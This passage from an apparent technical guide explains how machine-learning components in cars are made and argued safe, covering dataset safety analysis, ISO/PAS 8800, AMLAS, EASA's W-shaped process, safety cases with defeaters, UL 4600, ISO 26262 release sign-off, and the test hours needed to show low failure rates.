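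Hawkins notes that every refined requirement must trace either to something the AI team received (such as an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario) or to a possible cause of insufficient performance. The motorway example by Abbaspour and colleagues adds requirements based on general properties such as robustness and fairness. In that example, accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads.

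If the detector can meet its requirement in only part of the input space, the AI team has to report this to the vehicle team. The vehicle team may then have to restrict the function on unlit roads, for example, or add another sensor.

### Choosing the model and the architecture

At this step the team has to justify why the kind of model it chose can meet the requirements, and add measures for the errors that will remain. In the BSI example, ordinary software first checks each camera image and can reject one that is too dark or noisy, which may put the car into a safe state. The learned component then processes only the images that pass the check.

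SMIRK has a second filter, called a safety cage, that checks for input unlike the training data. It is meant to stop the car from braking for an animal or a traffic cone. The requirement on the network applies only to objects the radar has reported, so a pedestrian the radar misses doesn't count toward the network's miss rate. The vehicle team has to add the radar's misses to the network's.

The car's processor also limits which networks the team can use. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to evaluate how the processor differs from the computers used for development. A network that takes 300 milliseconds per image can't process ten images a second. Engineers may shrink it to make it faster, but small, dark figures could be the first thing it stops recognising. If no network that fits the processor can reach the limit at dusk, more training won't help, and the team has to reconsider the sensors,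 the processor or the requirement.

### Safety analysis of the data

Conventional software has no counterpart to training data, so ISO defines a separate V-shaped lifecycle for datasets, with requirements and design on one side, verification and validation on the other, and maintenance afterwards. Of the 13 pages on the individual steps in ISO's August 2024 draft, about six cover safety analysis, more than any other step.

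The analysis asks how the data could cause the detector to violate a safety requirement. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe four established methods that engineers can adapt:

- **Hazard and operability study (HAZOP):** engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. At dusk, these might suggest no cyclists, fewer children than in daylight, or labels drawn around shadows.
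- **Fault tree analysis (FTA):** they start from a missed pedestrian and work back through possible causes, such as too few examples of people in dark clothing.
- **Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA):** they go through the data or the labelling process piece by piece and ask what each possible mistake would do to the detector.
- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA):** they look for unsafe interactions, for instance between the people who change the labelling rules and those who retrain the model.

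Guidewords help find gaps early but depend on expert judgement. A fault tree shows the chain of causes more clearly but has to start from a known hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods, which would be a lot of work for a small team. A sensible minimum would probably be to use guidewords during the requirements stage and build a fault tree after each serious test failure.

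The analysis also checks the data against safety properties. ISO's list includes accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence is easy to lose without noticing. If neighbouring frames of one video end up in both the training and test data, the detector is tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

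The same thing can happen with places. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the training and test portions of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, often cover the same locations. When researchers separated the portions geographically, the scores of models that map the road dropped significantly. A team testing the pedestrian detector should keep whole streets, and preferably whole towns, out of the training data.

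### Dataset requirements and design

Each weakness found by the analysis leads to a countermeasure, which becomes a dataset requirement if it concerns the data. Hawkins groups these requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The dataset for the stop-sign detector must have images like those from the car's own camera, signs used on British roads, boxes that enclose the whole sign even when it is partly hidden, equal numbers of each sign, and every viable combination of six features.

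The number of combinations in the last requirement grows quickly. Rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, with three or four levels each, give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. Adding the types of sign multiplies that number. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, count 16,856 combinations with 43 signs and only three other features. They accept that full coverage is usually impossible, but expect the team to find the gaps systematically and explain why the system is safe despite them.

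For the pedestrian detector, the dusk requirement might lead to a requirement that the dataset include at least 5,000 different pedestrians within 40 metres at dusk, half of them on roads without street lamps and a quarter in rain. The team would have to derive the real numbers from the accuracy it needs and the differences it expects.

A dataset requirement can create a hazard. One example by Abbaspour and colleagues limits labelled pedestrians to those no more than 70% hidden, which is understandable because people can't reliably label someone who is mostly out of sight. However, a child stepping out from behind a parked car is more than 70% hidden at first, and a detector developed under this rule hasn't been trained or tested to detect the child at that moment. Safety analysts should report the limit to the vehicle team, which can decide whether radar or a lower speed has to compensate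 for it.

To meet these requirements, the team designs the dataset. It decides which images to record on the road, which to simulate or produce by altering existing ones, what additional information each image will carry, and how to divide the images between training and testing. The team also sets the labelling rules. One possible rule in AMLAS is to record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road. If half the labellers used the centre of the body instead, the position errors in the test results would partly be labelling errors.

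Image compression is also part of the design. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend that teams compress training and test images in the same way and check performance on rare, safety-critical scenes as well as on average. A compression setting that causes no visible loss in images taken at noon may erase a person in dark clothing at dusk.

### Collection, verification, validation and maintenance

Hawkins's example shows how much work it takes to adapt existing data. The team starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of signs, for a car meant for Britain. It removes signs that don't apply there, uses fewer images of the overrepresented speed limit signs, and combines rare wildlife warnings into one class. It then finds too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones and checks a random sample of them for realism.

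Combining the wildlife signs balances the dataset partly by removing the distinction between them. This is fine if the car reacts the same way to a deer sign and a cattle sign. Combining groups of pedestrians would be dangerous, because a team that merged wheelchair users with other adults could report a balanced dataset with almost no images of wheelchair users.

Labels need similar care. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled labels by discussing their disagreements than when they took a majority vote. Abbaspour and colleagues cite time savings of 33–36% for a labelling tool that proposes outlines of objects, with accuracy close to manual work. People still have to search for pedestrians the tool missed.

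Dataset verification checks the finished data against its written requirements. In another example by Abbaspour and colleagues, the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 fully labelled images. A collection of 11,000 fails because only 9,500 have labels. For the limit on hidden pedestrians, they test values near the boundary, where 69.9% and 70.0% pass and 70.1% fails. A sample labelled 70.0% also fails if the measurement is wrong.

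Such checks are easy to automate, but a dataset can pass all of them and still be unsuitable. In dataset validation, reviewers assess whether the data serves its intended use. Suppose the pedestrian dataset contains its 5,000 people at dusk, half of them on roads labelled "no street lamps". Reviewers notice in the images that shop windows light most of these roads. Every count is correct, but the dataset includes few people on dark country lanes. The team has to collect more images and correct the definition of an unlit road so that the next collection doesn't have the same problem.

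Teams that use well-known public datasets still need this step. In their review, Abbaspour and colleagues found that KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset explicitly address correctness and traceability, but address completeness and representativeness only partly or implicitly. These datasets were made for research, so nobody designed them around one car's operating conditions.

Maintenance keeps the data usable as the product and the world change. The team records versions, corrects labels and adds examples of new kinds of road users, such as people on electric scooters. It also replaces test images that developers have studied closely. Some of the new data comes from monitoring cars after release.

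### Training and choosing a model

Training produces many candidate models, and choosing among them is a safety decision. In the BSI example, developers start with a network from an autonomous truck, train many versions and discard those that fail on the internal test data. They then choose the version with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and record their reasons in a development log.

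They compare candidates by mean average precision, a single score that combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The required minimum is 0.90, but a model could reach it with excellent boxes and too many misses. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three original safety requirements. For the pedestrian detector, it would be simpler to keep the limits separate and reject any model that violates one.

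Borg and colleagues had the same problem with SMIRK. They concluded that the formula used to select a model contains essential trade-offs, so the whole project team must agree on it. They also found object detection scores so unintuitive that people needed training to interpret them. If developers set the formula alone, they may unknowingly decide how many unnecessary emergency stops are worth one fewer missed pedestrian.

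Sometimes no candidate model passes. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that fails more often in bright sunlight, in which case the team may go back and collect more images taken in those conditions. If new data doesn't help, the team may need to revisit the requirements. The development log records the changes already tried, so the team doesn't repeat them.

### Verifying the component

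People other than the developers then test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues want this data chosen to make the model fail, which takes a different approach from collecting good training examples. If developers see the difficult images, they may fix those cases without improving the model on similar ones.

Hawkins adds images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected model keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5, but a vehicle engineer can do little with that number until someone converts it into metres of visibility. Mathematical proofs can be just as hard to relate to real driving conditions. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof covering pixel changes below 0.06 is little help in predicting how a network will perform in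 rain.

In the invented example, the testers have video of 6,000 pedestrians at dusk. The limit of 1 miss in 500 allows 12 misses, but the detector misses 21, or about 1 in 286. The detector therefore fails at dusk, although it passes comfortably in daylight.

The safety analysis starts with the 21 misses. Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual order, which is to estimate how serious the failure is, find its root cause, and then choose measures to prevent, detect or control it. Suppose 15 of the missed people were walking in front of an oncoming car's headlights. The training data may be one cause, because the recording cars mostly drove on quiet streets and captured many people at dusk but few against bright lights. The camera might also be a cause, if glare leaves no visible outline.

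The team first checks whether people can see the pedestrians in the raw images. If they can, the team adds oncoming headlights to the dataset requirements, collects new video and retrains. If they can't, the team reconsiders the camera or the vehicle's safety concept. Either way, the next verification needs fresh test data, because the developers now know what was in the old test set.

### Integration and validation in the car

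A pedestrian detector that passes its own tests can still be unsafe in the car. The camera may sit lower than the team assumed, the processor may delay images when it gets hot, or the braking software may respond to a brief missed detection as if the pedestrian had left. Integration tests check how the detector works with these parts, and validation checks whether the whole system meets the requirement that the vehicle team originally allocated.

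Hawkins and colleagues list several ways to test without endangering anyone: using simulation, connecting the real hardware to a simulated road, driving on a closed track, and running the new system in shadow mode, where it makes decisions but another system controls the vehicle. Each method has limits. For example, simulators often model sensor noise poorly, and shadow mode can't show what would have happened after an unnecessary stop.

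SMIRK shows the limits of simulation. Its images came from a simulator, and Borg and colleagues found that this particularly weakened the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects someone put in it, while real roads have posters of people, shop dummies and oddly shaped bins. A low false-alarm rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on real streets.

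Validating the pedestrian detector might show that the car brakes too late at dusk, even though the retrained model meets its miss-rate requirement. The camera uses longer exposures in poor light and delivers six images a second instead of ten, so confirming a pedestrian takes longer than half a second. Retraining can't fix this, so the team has to change the camera settings or the four-out-of-five rule, and then recalculate the requirement that depended on it.

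### A case study without a camera

Skoglund and colleagues presented their study of the battery-charge model and its conventional monitor in June 2025. The model's inputs are voltage, current and temperature. The researchers applied ISO/PAS 8800 to the model and ISO 26262 to the rest. They left out ISO 21448 because the function uses no complex sensors such as cameras.

They treated the estimator as a sensor and took its possible failures from ISO 26262: a value out of range, a constant offset, a value stuck within the normal range, and oscillation. They then assigned the measures against each failure to the monitor or the AI. They worried most about an estimate that is too low, because it can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

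The experiment tested how stuck input bits affect a recurrent neural network, a type of model suited to data that changes over time. Other researchers had trained the network on six discharge cycles, and it uses 300 successive measurements for each estimate. Skoglund and colleagues permanently set one bit of an input to 0 or 1, repeated this for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data.

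Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature. The effect depended on the battery's charge. With a bit stuck at 1, the largest deviations occurred below about 44% charge for voltage, above about 72.6% for current and below 32.9% for temperature. This is partly because the inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1, and a stuck bit has no effect when its correct value is already 1. A test at a single charge level could therefore have missed a serious fault.

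With bits stuck at 0, temperature had the most corrupted data but the smallest errors in the estimates, so the size of an input error was a poor guide to its effect. Skoglund and colleagues attribute this to how the model weights its inputs internally, which is hard to inspect. The study shows how to find sensitive inputs, but it doesn't show that the complete system is safe. The monitor still needed its own evaluation, and the researchers left most of the other failures for later work.

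### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS comes from the University of York and applies to any autonomous system with a learned component, including medical devices and aircraft. Hawkins is its lead author, so the similarity to the BSI example is no accident. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages, each of which ends with a section of the safety case:

1. **Scoping.** The team takes the system's safety requirements, architecture and environment, and determines what the learned component has to achieve. A second sensor or a human check may reduce its share.
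2. **Safety requirements.** It turns these needs into measurable performance and robustness, then validates them through expert review or simulation.
3. **Data management.** It writes data requirements and produces three separate datasets, for development, internal testing and verification. A log records why the team chose this data.
4. **Model learning.** It trains and compares candidates. If none passes the internal tests, it returns to the data or the requirements.
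5. **Model verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the hidden data or prove some of its properties mathematically. A failure can reopen any of the three previous stages.
6. **Deployment.** The team integrates the model, predicts its errors and checks that the system tolerates them. It repeats this stage for every update.

In the sixth stage, the team keeps a log of erroneous behaviour, based on the failures it saw in testing, and designs a response to each. For example, if a pedestrian disappears behind a lamp post for two frames, the system can ignore the gap because the pedestrian is still there. Projects using other methods could easily adopt this practice.

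SMIRK was, as far as its developers knew, the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. Even with a very restricted set of operating conditions, the safety case was large, with 34 separate pieces of documentation. The developers tested the method in a simulator, so their experience is better evidence of the workload than of safety on the road. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* criticises AMLAS for the effort it requires, its reliance on manual work and its limited treatment of systems that learn or adapt during operation.

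### The W-shaped process in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its own learning process in 2020, developed with the Swiss company Daedalean. EASA later built the process into its guidance for machine learning, which it most recently extended in March 2024. The diagram of the process looks like a W because a second V for learning sits inside the usual V of aircraft development.

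In the first half of the W, the applicant refines the requirements, manages the data, plans the training, trains the model and verifies the result. In the second half, engineers first convert the trained model into what EASA calls the inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft's computer. They then verify the model again in this form and integrate it into the system. An independent check of the data and the learning process runs alongside these steps.

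Verifying twice makes sense because conversion can change the model. Engineers often store its parameters with fewer digits to save memory, and borderline detections may then disappear. Under this process, the model would have to pass the tests with pedestrians at dusk on the training computer and again on the final chip. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires evaluating the differences between the two, but the W makes the second verification hard to overlook.

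EASA's guidance covers models that finish learning before they enter service, and focuses on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It is also meant to connect aviation rules with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

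### Where the three agree, and what each leaves out

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS | EASA's W-shaped process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Road vehicles | Autonomous systems in any industry | Aviation |
| Starting point | Safety requirements from the vehicle | Safety requirements from the system | Requirements for the aircraft system and its AI component |
| Most detailed on | Data, and the connection to other vehicle standards | The argument each stage has to support | Checks before and after conversion for the target computer |
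| Main omission | Hazard analysis of the vehicle | Hazard analysis, and the rest of the system's safety case | Learning during operation |

In all three processes, the team starts from the surrounding system, sets specific requirements for the data, keeps test data separate and expects to return to earlier steps. Somebody else decides the acceptable miss rate. A team could therefore switch between the processes without changing much of its daily work.

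The choice between ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS mainly affects what the team has to add. A carmaker using ISO/PAS 8800 can borrow AMLAS's argument patterns, which are free to read and more explicit about why each document is needed. A team that starts with AMLAS has to find its own hazard analysis and rules for faults in hardware and conventional software. Either team would benefit from adopting aviation's second verification, which takes little extra work once the test data exists and catches errors that testing on the development computers cannot reveal.

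## How is it decided that the system is safe enough to release?

After validation, the team building the emergency braking system has many test reports, analyses and reviews. No single one shows that the car is safe enough to sell, so the safety case connects them in one argument. Independent people then check that argument, and a named person decides whether to release the car.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

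A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds enough pedestrians at dusk". Evidence is what people have observed or measured. The argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim. Engineers usually draw these as a tree, with one claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. Safety cases often fall short of this. For example, a team may list the known hazards, show that each is under control, and conclude that the system is safe, but this only follows if the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a side claim that the list is complete and ask for evidence of that too. Assumptions about the driver or the camera enter the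 case in the same way.

The team starts the safety case before most of the evidence exists. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking each gap with the side claim "something missing here" so that nobody forgets it.

They also want the team to record its doubts, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a video in which the detector misses a child in full view. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't establish the claim, such as test images that come from the same streets as the training images. For each defeater, the team has to show that the doubt is unfounded, change the system or the case, or accept what remains as a residual doubt and explain why.

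### A short safety case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the top claim is that the detector is safe enough to trigger emergency braking in this car model, at up to 60 km/h and with an attentive driver. An invented and much shortened case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses few enough pedestrians | Tests on unused video, by group and lighting | Few people at dusk walk in front of headlights | New video, retraining and a new test |
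| It rarely reports people who aren't there | 300,000 km without unnecessary hard braking | The routes had few posters of people | Extra drives past posters and shop dummies |
| It places people accurately enough | Position errors measured on a test track | The track was flat, and slopes shift people in the image | None yet |
| Detector errors can't cause harm in any other way | Hazard analysis and fault trees | The detector may find everyone, but too late | A limit on delay, with its own test |
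| The assumptions about the car hold | Written confirmation from the camera, radar and brake teams | Another team wants the detector for hands-free driving | The case covers emergency braking only |
| The car contains the detector that the team tested | Configuration record | Conversion for the car's chip may have changed the model | The tests repeated on the chip |

The doubt about slopes is still unresolved, so the case doesn't yet support a release. The team could test on hills or argue that the error is too small to matter.

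A real case also has to deal with measures that reduce one hazard and increase another. SMIRK's safety cage, which rejects unfamiliar input, is an example. Borg and colleagues tested the system on about 209,000 images. Without the cage, the network reported false pedestrians in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1%. The cage reduced this to 0.015%, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%.

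The average also hides the system's lower accuracy for partly hidden pedestrians. With the cage, the system missed them in 226 of 1,031 images, or 22%. Borg and colleagues recorded this lower accuracy in their log of erroneous behaviour. A carmaker would need a further argument that the car is safe despite it.

### How strong is the evidence?

A passed test is strong evidence only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

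(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a good detector has a 90% chance of passing the dusk test and a bad one has a 10% chance. The measure is then 0.8. If the test images come from the training streets, a bad detector might have an 80% chance of passing, and the measure falls to about 0.06. These probabilities are guesses, and in most cases Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough ratings such as low, medium and high. The main benefit is that someone has to ask whether a bad detector would also have passed.

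Combining confidence across the whole safety case is harder. If every step is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim below it. Twenty claims at 99% each give 82%, and twenty at 95% give 36%. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 published methods for calculating confidence, which found that all of them could produce implausible results.

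A simpler method is to count how many of the recorded doubts the team has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. A team could resolve nine trivial doubts and leave the one serious doubt open. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), calculating confidence is still a research topic, and in many situations people judge qualitatively whether the remaining doubts matter.

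Assurance 2.0 does not supply a threshold for release either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied the method to AI misuse for cyberattacks, concludes that practitioners have to propose their own. Confidence figures are therefore more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to release a car.

### Assurance 2.0 applied to a self-driving system

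In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, researchers at the University of Warwick and a co-author at the British company Wayve apply Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, Wayve's self-driving system, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. They look for a way to make sure a safety case leaves nothing out. They divide the top claim into three phases, which are requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. These phases contain 15 steps, such as test planning and incident handling.

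For each step, the team has to argue that the people, tools, methods, materials (such as data and documents) and organisational environment are suitable, and show how it measured the quality of each. This produces at least 150 smaller cases before anyone adds a doubt. The researchers made 15 Excel worksheets to collect the information because drawing such a large diagram by hand is impractical.

Much of the evidence in the published parts concerns the development process. For test planning, for example, this includes the test manager's CV and a report that the manager is suitably qualified. Good testers are necessary, but a car can be unsafe even if good testers worked on it, so this evidence does little to distinguish a safe car from an unsafe one. The structure helps a team notice a forgotten subject, such as the tools used in test planning, but it can't show that the team has thought of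 every dangerous situation on the road.

### UL 4600: a standard for the safety case

UL 4600 (UL, 2023), a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, addresses the content of the safety case. It does not cover emergency braking, because a person is driving, but it does cover a driverless taxi with the same detector. The current third edition is 291 pages long. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard as technology-neutral and non-prescriptive, so a company may choose its own design and methods.

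The standard contains long lists of topics, called prompt elements, that the team has to consider. A company can exclude a difficult condition from the vehicle's operating conditions, but it has to argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow. Snow may still start falling during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough for their risk to be acceptable.

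UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the vehicle. It does not address how much risk society should accept, and it describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Two companies could therefore both conform to it with different levels of risk. A fixed pass mark would make comparison easier, but it would have to suit both a slow shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a motorway. UL 4600's approach seems reasonable as long as a regulator or the company's management has separately set a limit on risk.

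*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a main contributor to the standard and last updated in 2021, explains the assessment. Experts from the development team assess the technical content. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessment report covers how far the company conforms but not the contents of the safety case, which the company doesn't have to show to anyone outside.

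This arrangement protects trade secrets, but the people who examine the technical argument most closely also developed the vehicle. The independent assessor should therefore know enough about machine learning to question the argument itself as well as its completeness.

### Who checks the case and signs the release under ISO 26262

ISO 26262-2 groups the independent checks under the name confirmation measures:

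- **Confirmation review:** a reviewer examines one work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, and judges whether it provides convincing evidence of its contribution to functional safety.
- **Functional safety audit:** an auditor examines how the project carried out the processes that functional safety requires.
- **Functional safety assessment:** an assessor judges whether the product as a whole achieves functional safety, using the results of the reviews and the audit. The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

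The reviewer of the hazard analysis always needs the highest degree of independence, I3 (independent of the author's department), because this analysis determines the integrity level for everything else. For the safety case, the required independence rises from I1 (someone other than the author) at ASIL B to I3 at ASIL D. ISO recommends an audit and an assessment at ASIL B but requires both at ASIL C, with independence I2 (outside the author's team), and at ASIL D, with I3.

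The integrity level therefore affects who may assess the braking system. Borg and colleagues rated unnecessary braking in SMIRK as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to control. If a carmaker rated this hazard ASIL C, a colleague from the detector team could not assess the system.

A company may release a product for production only if the safety case and the reports on the confirmation measures give enough confidence that the product is functionally safe. The release document has to include the responsible person's name and signature, the date, and the exact version and configuration. ISO doesn't specify that person's job, so the company has to decide who can authorize the release. For a learned detector, the configuration should identify the frozen parameters and the datasets used to produce them.

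Borg and colleagues found that companies in the SMIRK project were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability. The project largely removed traces of which partner had contributed what. A research project can do this, but a carmaker that did the same would have nobody to ask why it accepted a known weakness.

ISO 21448 has its own pre-release evaluation for functional insufficiencies, which a positive assessment under ISO 26262 doesn't cover. The person who signs the release needs the results of both.

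### How many test hours are enough?

Test driving can provide direct evidence of how often a system fails, but demonstrating a low failure rate takes a long time. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* on a Chinese-led project, announced in September 2026, for an international standard on AI safety in vehicles. Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving.

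Suppose failures occur independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of no failures in T hours is then e^(−λT). This is 5% when λT is about 3, so if a test of T hours produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure in 10,000 hours, the team needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure.

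If one failure occurs, the calculation has to use the probability of zero or one failure, which is e^(−λT)(1 + λT). This is 5% when λT is about 4.74, so the team needs about 47,400 hours.

| Failures during the test | Hours needed to show at most 1 failure per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

A hundred cars driving ten hours a day complete 30,000 hours in a month. A system that only just meets the limit would average three failures in that time, so it has only a 5% chance of having none and passing. A system with half the failure rate allowed by the limit would pass about 22% of the time. For a 74% chance of passing, the failure rate has to be a tenth of the limit.

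The team also has to fix the length of the test in advance. If it plans to stop after 30,000 hours without a failure, but to continue to 47,400 hours after one failure, the system gets two chances to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to counting pedestrians. In the earlier dusk test with 6,000 pedestrians, the limit of 1 miss in 500 allowed 12 misses. With exactly 12 misses, the measured rate would equal the limit, but the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 310. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit, the team could accept at most 6 misses.

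These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant, although in reality it may be much higher at dusk or in rain.
- Failures are independent, whereas one badly lit crossing may cause several.
- The test hours represent the roads, weather and people the car will meet after its release.
- Somebody notices every failure and applies a definition written before the test.
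- The system doesn't change during the test.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this kind of reasoning with the Bayesian approach, which gives a probability that the failure rate is below the limit. It requires people to state what they believed before the test. If they consider all failure rates equally plausible, the upper bound is again 3/T. Conservative Bayesian methods need only a few justified beliefs and assume the worst about the rest. Earlier versions covered only tests without failures, because their developers had systems such as nuclear protection in mind. The 2020 paper extends the methods to vehicles and allows for failures, since AI systems do fail in operation.

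### Why a new model weakens the old evidence

Suppose the detector has completed 30,000 hours without a failure and the team then retrains it to recognise more wheelchair users. The old detector's record would be the same whether the new one is good or bad, so by itself it isn't evidence of either. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion in a similar example. Engineers had a program that judges test results, but they had validated it against an earlier version of the system, and the requirements had since changed slightly. Without further evidence, that validation was worth nothing for the changed requirements.

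The hours from the old detector regain some value if the team can show how the two detectors are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods for applying earlier evidence to a changed vehicle. One method assumes that the change was an improvement. Another uses prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which is hard to justify for a detector that everyone expects to miss some people.

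Assuming that the new model is better is also risky, because retraining can make a detector worse for some groups. The team would have to rule this out before relying on the test hours driven with the old model. With a hundred test cars and a new model every month, the team would barely finish one test before the next model arrived.

### The objection that nobody has set the AI's target

However good a test is, it needs a limit to judge the results against. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the limit for the AI as given. The paper describes the process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It also finds that ISO 21448 suggests deriving such limits from the acceptable risk for the vehicle but is vague about how. The problem is smaller for emergency braking, because an attentive driver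 can make up for many of the system's misses.

The BMW team starts with the rate at which people are injured. In its illustrative example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of comparable traffic. The automated system must have a lower rate, by a chosen safety factor. Showing this by test driving alone would take at least 20 million hours without such an injury, or about 55 years with a hundred cars each driving ten hours a day.

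Instead, the team divides the permitted risk among dangerous situations. One is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane:

1. The car meets this situation about once every 50 hours.
2. If the system doesn't react, a collision is certain, and one in ten collisions is fatal.
3. The team allows one death per billion hours from this situation.
4. The system may therefore fail to react in at most one of 2 million encounters.

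The system has three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), because no test track can provide millions of encounters. The car brakes if at least two channels detect an obstacle. In a simplified example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the expected probability that at least two miss the same person is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters.

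The team then models how speed, vehicle type and other factors affect the sensors and the severity of a crash, and simulates the situation many times. In the paper's example, the first estimate of the risk was about seven times what was permitted for the whole system. The car's speed contributed most, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

This method produces the kind of target that ISO/PAS 8800 takes for granted, but it has several weaknesses. The most important is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose low sun and spray make the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. These misses alone would create about nine times the calculated risk, and a test with 1,000 encounters would have only a 10% chance of including one. The BMW team warns about shared causes and models the ones it knows,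 but it can't model a cause that nobody has thought of. It also acknowledges that no method can guarantee a complete list of dangerous situations.

The estimates are also less cautious than a 95% upper bound. After 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure, the formula in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives 5 failures per 10,000 hours, which is an average over the plausible rates. The 95% upper bound is 15 per 10,000 hours. The simulation excludes software bugs because the team relies on the measures in ISO 26262 to make them rare enough.

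The method also depends on a design with parts that engineers can test separately. Wayve uses a single network, so there are no separate channels whose misses engineers could count. City driving also involves many more situations than a motorway traffic jam. The method therefore answers the objection well for BMW's product, but it is much less certain to work for a driverless taxi.

The Chinese-led project will face the same task. Li says developers must further divide the limit of one failure per 10,000 hours among AI subsystems in different scenarios. The limit is also much higher than the injury rate in BMW's example. A system could meet both only if fewer than about one in 670 failures led to a severe or fatal injury. Somebody has to justify that ratio before the 30,000 test hours can be used as evidence about injuries.

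### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it a natural concern, since the people who build a safety case are trying to support the system. Independent reviewers help, but they usually get involved only occasionally, mostly towards the end. The Warwick researchers add that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

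SMIRK's public safety case shows how easily a favourable reading can go unnoticed. The written requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the table of test results gives the limit as 3%. With the safety cage, the result was 2.3%, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met the requirement. The discrepancy may be a clerical error, but a reviewer who compared the two limits would have had to reject the claim.

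Recording defeaters makes it normal to look for such problems. But the same team chooses which doubts to record, and may choose the ones it can answer. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a different team could write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. This team has an easier task because it needs only one serious unanswered doubt. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby said the usefulness of countercases still needed to be evaluated, so the idea is promising but lacks strong evidence.

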